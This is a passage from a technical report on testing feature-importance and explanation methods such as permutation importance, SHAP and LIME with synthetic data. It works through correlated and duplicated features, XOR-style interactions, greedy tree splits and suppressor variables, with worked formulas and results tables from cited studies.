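They explain the mechanism with a smaller example, in which Y is X₁ plus a little noise and X₂ is an irrelevant feature correlated 0.9 with X₁. The 200 training points lie near the diagonal of a square, but shuffling X₂ spreads them over the whole square. Suppose a point has 0.9 for both features and shuffling changes its X₂ to 0.1. The correct prediction is still 0.9. But a decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average of the training points in each one, so the rectangle that covers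 the empty corner must reach the diagonal somewhere. In some trees it reaches the points where both features are high, and the prediction is about 0.9. In others it reaches the points where both are low, and the prediction is about 0.1. If a third of the trees predicted 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the forest would predict about 0.63, and X₂ would look important.

Neural networks instead give unstable predictions away from the diagonal. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on such data and found that the networks' predictions there differed widely from one another. An error in either direction adds to the squared loss, so this instability also raises the importance score.

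Analysts who repeatedly delete the lowest-ranked feature and retrain may therefore keep two correlated features that are weak predictors and throw out stronger ones. Hooker and colleagues limit their criticism to people who use importance to learn about the data, as opposed to auditing a fixed model. An auditor has less reason to worry, since the forest does respond to X₂ in the empty corner, but the score still mostly reflects the forest's behavior on rows it will never receive.

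### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and colleagues recommend either conditional permutation or retraining the model after dropping or shuffling the column. In their simulation, all these methods ranked the features in the same order, and none inflated the scores of the correlated pair.

Conditional importance and drop-and-retrain importance deflate the scores of correlated features. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, proves that for a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is 2β² times the part of its variance that the other features cannot explain. Dropping the column and retraining gives half of that. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the unexplained part of X₁ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so its conditional importance is 1.52. X₃ gets 2, although its coefficient is half as large.

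Real forests give similar results. In the xplainfi tutorial, conditional importance was 1.02 for X₁ and 1.09 for X₃. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 2.88 and 2, and Burk and colleagues measured 3.06 and 1.87. The conditional method would therefore fail a benchmark that requires scores to follow the coefficients, but for the opposite reason that ordinary shuffling would.

Treating correlated features as a group avoids both problems. Shuffling X₁ and X₂ together, so that each pair of values stays matched, gives an importance of 8 in the driver model and 7.6 in the mixed model. Hooker and Mentch point out that the separate scores don't determine the joint importance. The researcher must choose the groups in advance, which is easy with planted data but harder with real data.

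All the remedies require at least one additional model. Retraining means fitting the model again for each feature, and the result describes the training procedure more than the original model. Conditional replacement needs a model of how each feature depends on the others, unless the generator supplies it.

Retraining can also produce small false signals. When Burk and colleagues dropped columns from the correlated generator and retrained a forest, the pure noise column X₄ got an importance of 0.004, with a corrected p-value below 10⁻³². The spurious X₂ got 0.002. This is probably because a forest chooses each split from a random subset of the columns, so removing any column changes how the trees grow. Hooker and colleagues mention a related problem with shuffling and retraining, which is that a column of noise can even improve predictions in very noisy data. They prefer to replace the feature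 conditionally and also retrain, which they consider close to a gold standard, but this requires the extra work of both steps.

### Identical copies dilute credit

Some generators plant several copies of the same driver, and real datasets often contain near-duplicates. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) analyse how this duplication affects Shapley values in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Malware detectors use features such as byte counts, text strings and file headers, and a single property of the file, such as compression, may affect many of them.

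Suppose m features each determine a hidden factor exactly, and the model uses only one of them. In the conditional version, whichever of the m features comes first reveals the factor, and the rest add nothing. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit, including the m − 1 features the model ignores. In the farm plots example, m was 2, so rain and umbrella sales each got 1 of the 2 tonnes.

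Planting copies of a feature can change the importance ranking even when the model stays the same. In the model 2X₁ + X₃, with both features at 1, X₁ gets a value of 2 and X₃ gets 1. Adding two exact copies of X₁ reduces its conditional Shapley value to 0.67, the same as each copy gets, so X₃ now ranks first. A benchmark that scores the top-ranked feature can therefore give different results depending on how many copies its designers planted.

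Mohseni and colleagues also derive a formula for a feature R that the model ignores but that correlates with a feature B that it uses. Writing g(B) for the model's output, the conditional Shapley value of R is

½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

With g(B) = 2X₁ and R = X₂, this equals the 0.9x₂ derived above. If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ were −0.9, X₂ would have a value of −0.9x₂ under the same model. An analyst who recomputed conditional values after the data changed could see a feature's value switch sign even though the model never used that feature.

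To test the 1/m result, they added exact duplicates of features to the EMBER-2018 malware dataset and explained two boosted-tree detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost. In one LightGBM test, they duplicated 20 features once each. The total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% the formula predicts.

With more duplicates, the results departed from the formula, which predicts that a feature with 100 copies would keep only about 1% of its original credit. LightGBM's loss stayed mostly between 40% and 50% as the number of duplicates rose to 100, with a mean of 44.6%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that LightGBM splits on only a few of the copies, so the rest have no effect. XGBoost's results were erratic, with a mean loss of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. In some groups of features the originals lost more than 80% of their credit, and in others they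 gained credit.

The paper describes the detectors as fixed and attributes the shifts to the explanation. But it also explains the results by which copies the trees split on, and trees can only split on copies that were available during training. This implies that the detectors were retrained. If so, the experiment differs from the theorem, which concerns a model that uses only the original feature. The retrained models may have spread their splits over the copies, and SHAP may have reported this correctly. Chen and colleagues' comparison of the lasso and the elastic net showed the same ambiguity, since credit can spread in either the model or the explanation. To separate the two, one would have to explain the original detector with the copies added only as extra inputs that it does not use.

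### A correlation that appears only after training

It is possible to plant a correlation that the model had no opportunity to learn. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, use this design to test for what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation works backwards from the model's output and credits features that match it. Their tabular generator has six features, of which two drive the outcome:

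y = x₁ · sin(x₁) · log(1 + |x₂|) + ε

The other four are noise during training. At test time, one of them becomes 0.8 times the outcome plus noise. The model did not learn this link, so crediting the altered feature is an error under both the causal key and the model key, provided the model ignores that column. In the Adaptive-CaRe data, by contrast, training encouraged the model to learn the spurious link.

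Tan and colleagues combine two quantities into an inversion score. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when they perturb that feature. F is the average change in the output when they remove a feature, weighted by its attribution. The score is √((R² + (1 − F)²)/2), and lower is better. They also measure alignment, the cosine similarity between the attributions and the planted importances, where higher is better. The table gives both measures as percentages, before and after they planted the correlation. It includes results for their image classifier, with a bright pixel as the planted feature, and their text classifier, with an irrelevant word.

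| Model | Method | Inversion score | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 24.0 → 38.2 | 88.6 → 83.3 |
| Random forest | LIME | 21.8 → 39.9 | 85.9 → 81.4 |
| Support vector machine | SHAP | 23.8 → 38.8 | 88.2 → 84.7 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 24.0 → 40.5 | 87.9 → 82.6 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 25.7 → 42.3 | 88.4 → 83.3 |
| Neural network | LIME | 26.8 → 43.6 | 89.1 → 85.2 |
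| Image classifier | SHAP | 46.4 → 62.8 | not measured |
| Image classifier | LIME | 53.8 → 62.1 | not measured |
| Text classifier | SHAP | 60.9 → 70.8 | not measured |
| Text classifier | LIME | 58.0 → 58.5 | not measured |

The inversion score rose in every case. On tabular data with a neural network, it rose further when Tan and colleagues strengthened the correlation or planted more spurious features. They conclude that all the explanation methods suffer from inversion to some degree.

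The score is a poor basis for that conclusion because a perfect explanation can score badly. In a linear model, changing a feature changes its interventional Shapley value and the output by the same amount. The correlation R is therefore 1, the worst possible value, even though the explanation is correct. F depends on the unit of measurement. For plot D in the rain model, the correct attributions are 2, 1 and 0, and setting each feature to its average changes the prediction by the same amounts, so F is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1)/3 = 1.67. If the farmer records yields in tens of tonnes, F is 0.167 for the same explanation. Most of the reported increases also come from F. For the random forest with SHAP, R rose only from 8.7% to 11.4%, while F fell from 67.3% to 47.3%.

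Alignment is better evidence, since it compares the attributions directly with the planted answer. It fell in all six tabular cases, but only by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the models, because a forest or a network trained on a finite sample usually keeps a slight dependence on noise columns, and the altered column takes on values that it may never have had in training. Tan and colleagues checked that the models predicted well on ordinary test data, which doesn't rule this out. A direct check would be to alter the column and see whether the predictions change.

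## Planting a feature that matters only in combination with another

Umbrella sales, the correlated copy and the fever each correlate with the outcome on their own, so a table of correlations would reveal them. A researcher can also plant a feature that has no correlation with the outcome by itself but completely determines it in combination with a second feature. This test is harder to interpret because an analyst may discard the feature during screening, the model may fail to learn the combination, or the explanation method may miss it when dividing credit between the features.

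### XOR and functions that resemble it

The two coins of Ewald and colleagues follow the XOR function ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Fryer and colleagues write it as

Y = X₁(1 − X₂) + X₂(1 − X₁)

and set each input to 1 half the time. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) calls XOR maximally synergistic, because one input does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the output until the other is available too.

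*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) works out which inputs an explanation should mark for several logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so every input matters to that output, but a single 0 is enough to explain an output of 0. In an XOR gate, flipping any input flips the output, so every input always matters.

AND is an interaction, but not a pure one. To see this, code each input as s = +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The two functions become

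XOR = ½ − ½s₁s₂

AND = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

The terms with a single s are main effects, which are what each feature contributes on average over the values of the others. XOR has no main effects. When the features are fair coin flips, the two main effects and the interaction in AND have equal variance, so two thirds of the output's variance comes from features acting alone.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows how this can make a benchmark misleading. An earlier simulation tested whether random forests can learn interactions between genetic variants, and the results were discouraging. Its "interaction only" generator multiplied two variants coded as in the AND example, so it also contained main effects. Another generator added a separate effect for one variant, which tripled that variant's main effect but left the interaction unchanged. Once the paper separated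 the effects, the results supported the milder conclusion that, among equally strong interactions, forests more easily recover those whose features also have strong main effects.

Whether a product is a pure interaction depends on how the features are distributed. X₁X₂ is pure if the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. If the researcher adds 1 to each feature, the product becomes X₁X₂ + X₁ + X₂ + 1, and each feature predicts the outcome on its own.

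### Early versions in feature-selection data

Researchers built such data long before SHAP, to test programs that choose which features to keep. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes a small dataset called Correlated XOR, which has five binary features and the outcome Y = X₁ XOR X₂. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ the opposite of X₃. X₄ is an interaction-driven proxy because a model can use it in place of X₂, but only together with X₁.

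John and colleagues applied four published definitions of relevance to this dataset. The first requires that a feature appear in every logical formula for the outcome. Only X₁ qualifies, because X₂ and X₄ can replace each other. The second, like the statistical key of Wilming and colleagues, requires that a feature change the probability of the outcome by itself, and no feature does. Under the third, a feature is relevant if it is informative about the outcome and the other features taken together. All five qualify, including X₃ and X₅, which don't help predict the outcome but do predict each other. The fourth requires that a feature add information about the outcome once all the others are available, and again only X₁ qualifies.

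They concluded that relevance has two degrees. Removing a strongly relevant feature lowers a model's accuracy, while a weakly relevant feature adds information to some subset of the other features. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. This gives a sensible list of useful features, but it doesn't distinguish the driver X₂ from its proxy X₄ because both carry the same information.

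Their experiments included a larger version where the outcome is the parity of five bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and five more columns are noise. A decision tree trained on 100 rows had an error of 50%, the same as guessing. Backward elimination, which starts with all the columns and removes them one at a time, reduced the error to 0%. Forward selection starts with no columns and adds the most helpful one, but here it has no basis for choosing because no single bit helps on its own.

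John and colleagues also combined an interaction with a decoy. The outcome in their CorrAL dataset is (A₀ AND A₁) OR (B₀ AND B₁). An extra feature, the decoy, matches the outcome 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for each true driver. Tree-building programs therefore split on the decoy first and produced a worse tree than without it. Backward elimination cut the error from 18.8% to 0%.

The best-known dataset of this kind is Madelon, which Isabelle Guyon created for a feature-selection competition in 2003. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Madelon* (2008) describes points in 32 clusters, one at each corner of a five-dimensional cube. The five coordinates are the informative features. Madelon adds 15 linear combinations of them, which are proxies in this report's sense, and 480 "probes" that carry no information, for a total of 500 columns.

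Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, say that Madelon illustrates how to select features when none is informative by itself. Its designers assigned the clusters to the two classes at random, not by parity as people sometimes say. With 16 clusters in each class, a given coordinate has exactly zero association with the class only about 28% of the time. Otherwise, one side of the cube has a small surplus of one class, which a screen of single features could find given enough data. Madelon is therefore a hard interaction problem but not a pure one. Still, on Madelon all the best-ranking groups used a Gaussian kernel, which lets a classifier draw curved boundaries.

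*Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization* (2017) used a purer design, with four classes and ten features. Three of the features determine the class jointly, and each is independent of it alone. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, adapted the idea to test explanations. They drew ten independent normal features and used only two:

P(Y = 1 | X) ∝ exp(X₁X₂)

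They trained a neural network on the data and ranked the features for each case with six methods, including their own, L2X, which learns to pick the most informative subset. They scored each method by the median rank of the true features, which is 1.5 at best. L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT (which passes credit backwards through a network) did best. Saliency did less well, perhaps because the slope of X₁X₂ with respect to X₁ is X₂, so when X₂ is close to zero, X₁ gets almost no saliency however large it is.

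The paper assumes, based on the network's error rate, that the network learned the right features. But if the formula means that the log odds of Y = 1 are X₁X₂, even the best possible classifier is right only about 63% of the time. The error rate would then lie between about 37%, for a network that has learned the interaction fully, and 50%, for one that has learned nothing. Because that range is narrow, measuring how much the network has learned requires a large test sample.

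### Building an interaction-driven proxy

A researcher can turn the example of the rain gauge with faulty wiring into a data generator with an adjustable parameter. Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally common, a wet season brings a good harvest (Y = +1), a dry season brings a poor one (Y = −1), and nobody recorded the rain. The researcher then builds the proxy in three steps.

1. Draw the wiring Z for each farm independently of the harvest. Z is +1 (correct) with probability q and −1 (backwards) otherwise.
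2. Set the gauge reading to P = Z·Y. A correctly wired gauge reads +1 in a good season, and a backwards one reads −1.
3. Give the model P and Z as features and Y as the outcome.

| Z | Y | P = Z·Y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

P and Y both average zero and have variance 1, so their correlation is E[PY] = E[ZY²] = E[Z] = 2q − 1. If every gauge works, q is 1 and the reading equals the outcome. As q falls towards 0.5, the misleading gauges cancel more of the correct ones and the correlation approaches zero. (A 2026 test of agreement between models, discussed later, compares mild with strong cancellation.) But Z² is always 1, so Z·P = Z²·Y = Y for any q, and a model that uses both Z and P can predict every harvest.

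The three answer keys differ here too. The causal key contains neither P nor Z, because rain produced the harvest. The statistical key contains P unless q is exactly 0.5, and it never contains Z. The model key for f = Z·P contains both. Like a suppressor variable, Z is useful only for interpreting another feature. Carbohydrate intake has the same role in the diabetes test. In text, word order can have this role if a pair of words predicts the label in only one order.

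For f = Z·P, the model makes no errors before shuffling, so a feature's permutation importance is the error rate after shuffling it. Shuffling P changes its value half the time, and each change reverses the prediction, so the importance of P is 0.5. Shuffling Z switches its value between +1 and −1 with probability 2q(1 − q), and each switch also reverses the prediction, so the importance of Z is 2q(1 − q).

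The Shapley values come from the two possible orders. Revealing Z first does not change the expected prediction, because P averages zero. Revealing P first changes it to (2q − 1)P. Averaging the contributions over both orders gives

φ_P = ½P(Z + 2q − 1)

φ_Z = ½P(Z − 2q + 1)

P and Z are independent, so the interventional and conditional versions agree. The table gives the average size of these values over all farms.

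| q | Correlation of P with Y | Accuracy from P alone | Permutation importance, P | Permutation importance, Z | Mean absolute Shapley value, P | Mean absolute Shapley value, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The permutation importance of P is 0.5 in every row, although P's correlation with the outcome drops from 1 to 0. At q = 0.5, the two features have equal Shapley values for every farm. Each is 0.5 when the prediction is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1. Fryer and colleagues found the same symmetry when they trained an XGBoost model on 10,000 rows of XOR data, and SHAP gave both features a score of 3.19.

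At q = 0.5, shuffling either column or both reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Each column therefore has a permutation importance of 0.5. The two importances add up to 1, which is twice the accuracy the model loses when both columns are shuffled. As with deletion in the rain × fertiliser example, each score counts the whole joint effect, so the scores are not shares of the model's accuracy.

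Simpler tools assign both features zero importance at q = 0.5. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes variable ranking, which scores each feature from its own values and the outcome, without regard to the other features. Ranking is fast because n features require only n scores. Correlation, mutual information and the accuracy of a single-feature classifier are all at chance level for both P and Z. A linear model given both columns does no better, because neither column correlates with Y or with the other, so the best coefficients are zero.

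A model could rely on P alone instead of the combination and, at q = 0.75, be right 75% of the time. If most gauges on the test farms are backwards, with q = 0.25, its accuracy falls to 25%, while a model that predicts Z·P is still right every time. Changing the share of backwards gauges therefore reveals when a model ignores the wiring. To make the shortcut fail for the second model too, the researcher would have to break the rule P = Z·Y at test time.

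### Why greedy trees miss pure interactions

A two-level tree can represent Z·P exactly by splitting on Z and then on P in each branch. Standard tree algorithms have difficulty finding that tree because they are greedy. They choose each split for its immediate reduction in variance, without considering later splits. At q = 0.5, the harvest averages zero among both the correctly wired and the miswired farms, so splitting on Z removes no variance, and neither does splitting on P. If the data contain any other feature with even a small effect of its own, the algorithm splits on that feature instead.

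Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, prove a general version of this. They consider a pair of features that is independent of all the others and affects the average outcome only through a joint effect. Let m(X) be the average outcome for a row with features X, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a branch of the tree restricts X₁ to some set I₁, leaves X₂ unrestricted, and restricts the other features to I₃, …, I_d. Then

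E[m(X) | X₁ ∈ I₁, X₃ ∈ I₃, …, X_d ∈ I_d] = E[m(X) | X₃ ∈ I₃, …, X_d ∈ I_d]

The restriction on X₁ drops out, so both sides of any first split on X₁ have the same average outcome. By symmetry, the same is true of X₂. In a finite sample the averages differ slightly by chance, so the algorithm may split on X₁ anyway, but such a split competes with splits on other features that have real effects.

Blum and colleagues simulated the problem with six uniform features:

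Y = 10(X₁ − 0.5)(X₂ − 0.5) + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + X₆ + ε

The signal has a variance of about 1.03, of which 0.69 comes from the interaction. A carefully tuned random forest trained on 500 rows estimated the signal with a mean squared error of 0.518. A model that learned the four additive terms perfectly but missed the interaction would have an error of 0.69, so the forest learned some of the interaction but left about half of the signal's variance unexplained. Even a forest trained on a million rows had a larger error than two modified algorithms trained on 5,000.

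In a second simulation, the main effect was much stronger:

Y = 5(X₁ − 0.5)(X₂ − 0.5) + 5X₃ + ε

Ignoring the interaction adds only 0.17 to the error here. The forest's error was 0.19 with four features and 0.25 with 30, slightly worse than that of a model that used only the exact effect of X₃. Because X₃ accounts for 92% of the signal, the forest would still look good by ordinary standards, and a researcher who checked only its overall accuracy could conclude that it had learned the planted pair.

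A common suggestion is to let the forest consider only a few randomly chosen features at each split, so that X₁ or X₂ is sometimes tried. Blum and colleagues found that this can help in some settings, but in the first simulation forests did best when they considered all the features. The two modified algorithms instead change how splits are made. Interaction Forests can split the data on two features at once. Random Split Random Forests makes a random split, follows it with the best greedy split, and keeps the best of several such pairs. In the first simulation with 500 rows, their errors were 0.151 and 0.195, respectively. When the outcome had only additive effects, both did about as well as ordinary forests.

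In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) keep the greedy splits but grow a series of forests. Each later forest considers features in proportion to their impurity importance in the previous one. They tested this method on outcomes built from AND, OR and XOR rules, with up to 30% of the labels swapped. In many settings it recovered a complete rule, with as many as eight features, while ordinary forests rarely recovered interactions of more than two. The reweighting can only amplify importance that the first forest has assigned, so a pair of features that matters only in combination would remain hard to find if that forest missed it entirely.

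### When trees learn the interaction but misplace the credit

Fryer and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on only the two XOR features, and it classified XOR perfectly. But XGBoost's own importance score, a version of impurity importance, was about 1 for one feature and about 0 for the other, and either feature could get the higher score.

The cause is the order of the splits. If a tree splits on X₁ first, that split does not reduce the error. Splitting on X₂ in both branches then removes all of it, so X₂ gets all the credit. Splitting on X₂ first would give the same predictions but reverse the scores. Impurity importance therefore depends on how the tree was built, even when it is meant to describe what the model computes. Averaging over many trees can even out the scores if each feature comes first about equally often.

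*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where forests rank a main effect above two interacting factors. The paper studies how analysts' choices, such as how to clean the data, change a result. One approach is to run every combination of choices and train a model to predict the result from them. The paper tests this approach on three binary choices (c₁, c₂ and c₃) and the accuracy of each of the eight combinations. Switching c₁ or c₂ always changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, but whether it rises or falls depends on the other. Switching c₃ changes it by 4 points in a fixed direction. The correct ranking therefore puts c₁ and c₂ above c₃.

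| Method | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE, total effect | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000400 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Forest, impurity importance | 0.294 | 0.284 | 0.422 |
| Forest, permutation importance | 0.00054 | 0.00053 | 0.00073 |

DECIDE, the paper's own method, uses no model. It measures the variance caused by switching one choice while all the others are held fixed, then averages this variance over the settings of the others. It was the only method to match the key.

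Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the permutation result to the way forests sample their data. Each tree trains on eight rows drawn with replacement from the original eight, so about a third of the time it misses a given combination and must predict its result without having seen it. A model that had learned the function exactly would have permutation importances of 0.00125 for c₁ and c₂ and 0.0008 for c₃, which rank the features correctly. The forest's scores are 91% of the correct value for c₃ but only about 43% for the interacting features, c₁ and c₂. When the researchers let every tree use all eight rows and consider all the features at each split, permutation importance recovered the correct ranking. The failure came from the model and would probably shrink with many rows per combination.

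The impurity result has a different cause, which better training would not remove. The interaction accounts for 61% of the variance in the results and c₃ for 39%. Impurity importance counts the 61% once and, over many trees, splits it between c₁ and c₂, giving each about 30%. Even a perfect forest would therefore rank c₃ first. So would Shapley values for an exact model, which give c₃ 2 percentage points in each prediction and the other two 1.25 each, in absolute size. These methods divide the result among the factors, while the key ranks factors by how much switching each one changes the result. Both are reasonable ways to measure importance.

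### Low permutation importance as a sign of a poor model

The xplainfi package includes an interaction generator in which three independent features have mean 0 and variance 1:

Y = 2X₁X₂ + X₃ + ε

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. X₁ and X₂ have no main effects, so according to the package's overview, permutation importance will be low and conditional permutation importance high.

This is wrong for a model that has learned the function. Shuffling X₁ changes the error to 2X₂(X₁ − X̃₁) + ε. Since X₂ has a mean square of 1 and X₁ − X̃₁ has a variance of 2, the mean squared error rises by 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. X₂ also scores 8 and X₃ scores 2, so the interacting features score four times as high as the feature with a main effect. Conditional permutation gives the same scores because the features are independent.

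X₁ and X₂ have low permutation importance if the model has not learned their interaction. Suppose the model is 2aX₁X₂ + X₃, where a is the share of the interaction that it has learned. X₁ and X₂ each have an importance of 8a, and both rank below X₃ when a is less than 0.25. A model with a = 0 explains 19% of the variance of Y, compared with 95% for a = 1. A researcher who sees low scores for X₁ and X₂ should therefore check the model's accuracy before concluding that the explanation is at fault. The simulations of Blum and colleagues suggest that a random forest is a risky choice for this generator.

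X₁ does not change the average of Y here, but it does change the spread. The interaction term is small when X₁ is near zero and varies widely when X₁ is large. X₁ and Y are therefore dependent, and a strict reading of the statistical key would include X₁. A researcher who wants a feature to be fully independent of the outcome can use the ±1 construction with q = 0.5.

### What interaction indices add

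A list with one number per feature cannot show whether the features work together. At q = 0.5, the model f = Z·P and the additive model g = ½Z + ½P both predict 1 on a farm where both features are +1, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in either model. The average absolute Shapley values over all farms are also identical. But changing Z to −1 on that farm lowers the prediction of f to −1 and the prediction of g only to 0.

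An interaction index separates the two. For a pair of features, it is the joint contribution minus the individual ones:

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

Here v is the expected prediction given the known features, as in the Shapley formula. On the same farm, the index is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for f and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for g. With more than two features, methods average this difference over sets of other features that are already known.

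Another approach, DECIDE, splits the variance of the predictions. It computes a feature's main effect by averaging over all other features before measuring the variance. Subtracting this from the total effect leaves the part due to interactions. With these settings, the results match Sobol' indices, a standard way to measure which inputs drive a simulation. For the rain gauge at q = 0.75, the main effect of P is 0.25, that of Z is 0, and their interaction is 0.75. The total effects are 1 for P and 0.75 for Z, exactly twice the permutation importances in the table. Permutation importance includes the interaction but does not show how much of the score comes from it.

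*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a similar division in its generator. It mixes an additive signal with a pure interaction and raises the interaction's weight, which lowers the additive share of the signal from 100% to 25.5%. An additive explanation, which assigns each feature value a fixed contribution and sums these contributions, cannot reproduce the rest. In the rain gauge generator, the additive share is (2q − 1)², so q = 0.75 gives a share of 25% and is about as demanding as the strongest interaction setting in that paper.

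Interaction indices take much more computation as the number of features grows. Madelon's 500 columns form 124,750 pairs and about 255 billion groups of five. Checking only pairs can also miss interactions. If the outcome is the parity of three coins, every main effect and pairwise interaction in the variance decomposition is zero, and only the three-way term remains. As a compromise, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports two numbers per feature, its standalone effect and its interaction with all the other features combined. This keeps the output short but does not show which features interact with each other. In the paper's tests on fitted models, the method recovered interacting pairs slightly less precisely than two established interaction indices did.

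An index also detects interactions that training has introduced. The same paper found that random forests created small interactions between features whose effects were additive in the generator. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) found many more when it tested rules for selecting pairs. On additive data, a rule that judged each pair relative to the others kept an average of 16, 146 and 403 pairs from neural networks with 10, 30 and 50 features, about a third of all possible pairs. These interactions were tiny, with a median size of 0.16% of the spread in the predictions. On ten functions that did contain interactions, only 2% of the pairs selected by the same rule were false. A benchmark for interaction methods therefore needs some data with no interactions and a minimum size for an interaction to count.

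Correlated proxies are harder to filter out this way. In one design, the paper's own method returned the true pair and two false pairs involving proxies in 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost. The proxy pairs had about a seventh of the true pair's strength. All three pairs were correct by the model key, because the fitted model did use them, but two of the three were false by the generator's key.

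## Features that help a model but are unrelated to the outcome

The wiring of a rain gauge carries no information about the harvest, but a model needs it to interpret the reading. A feature unrelated to the outcome can also help without any interaction. Suppose a farmer weighs each load of grain on top of two identical crates and records the weight of one crate in a second column. The crate weight is unrelated to the harvest, but subtracting it twice from the scale reading gives the exact weight of the grain. The crate weight is a suppressor variable, which helps only by removing noise from another feature. Many explanation methods assign importance to suppressors, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

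### Why the best model relies on an unrelated feature

Wilming and colleagues describe the general case with a signal s and a distractor r, which are independent of each other:

x₁ = a₁s + d₁r

x₂ = d₂r

y = s

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁a₁s + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)r

The prediction equals s only if w₁a₁ = 1 and w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0, which gives w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂). With two crates under each load, a₁ = 1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, so the weights are 1 and −2, and the unrelated feature has the weight with the larger magnitude.

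To compare other scores, let the outcome be +1 or −1 with equal probability and let r be a normal variable with variance 1. The sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 69% of the time, x₂ alone does no better than guessing, and the two together always give the right class. The table gives each feature's scores in this model. The Shapley values are for a case with y = 1 and r = 1, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.

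| Score | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −2 |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row gives the suppressor nothing.

The model removes the noise by addition, so each extra unit of x₂ lowers the prediction by 2, whatever the value of x₁. In the rain gauge example, the effect of switching the wiring depends on the reading. A linear model can therefore make full use of a suppressor but not of the wiring. The partner features also differ, since the scale reading predicts the harvest somewhat by itself, while the gauge reading does not when half the gauges are backwards.

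Some interaction indices nevertheless do not distinguish such features from interactions, because in both cases a feature becomes informative only once another is known. For the case in the table, the index from the previous section is 0 with interventional values, which is correct for an additive model. With conditional values it is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which an analyst could mistake for an interaction in the model.

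### Suppressors in small images

Wilming and colleagues scaled the generator up to images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal is two blobs on the left side, one at the top and one at the bottom, and its sign depends on the class. The distractor is two blobs along the top, one overlapping the signal in the upper left corner and the other alone in the upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The answer key, F_dep, contains only the signal pixels, so any credit in the right half of the image is an error.

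They drew 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each dataset. The models performed at chance at the lowest strength, which had no signal, and were almost always right at the highest. Since the best possible classifier for this data is linear, a poor choice of model can't explain the results.

One of the two metrics was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other metric was precision at 90% specificity, which is the fraction of pixels above a threshold that are important. The threshold is the lowest one that at least 90% of the unimportant pixels fall below.

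The second score, precision, is meant not to penalize missed features. A model may need only some of the signal pixels, so an explanation isn't necessarily wrong to leave out the others. For example, suppose an image has 10 important and 40 unimportant pixels, and an explanation gives high scores to 4 of the important ones and zero to everything else. Its AUROC is only 0.7, because the 6 missed pixels tie with the unimportant ones. Its precision is 100%, because every pixel above the threshold is important.

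This leniency depends on the remaining 46 pixels having scores of zero. If they had small random scores instead, the threshold would fall until it included 4 unimportant pixels, and precision would drop to about 54%, compared with 71% for a perfect ranking of all 10 important pixels. Missed features therefore still lower the score for methods that give every pixel a nonzero score.

At medium and high signal strength, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median AUROC of about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well. Two older methods, Pattern and FIRM, approached perfect scores at the highest strength, as did two extensions of Pattern to neural networks. The ranking was similar for precision. Permutation importance assigned much less importance to the lower left blob, which contains only signal, than to the upper right blob, which contains only distractor.

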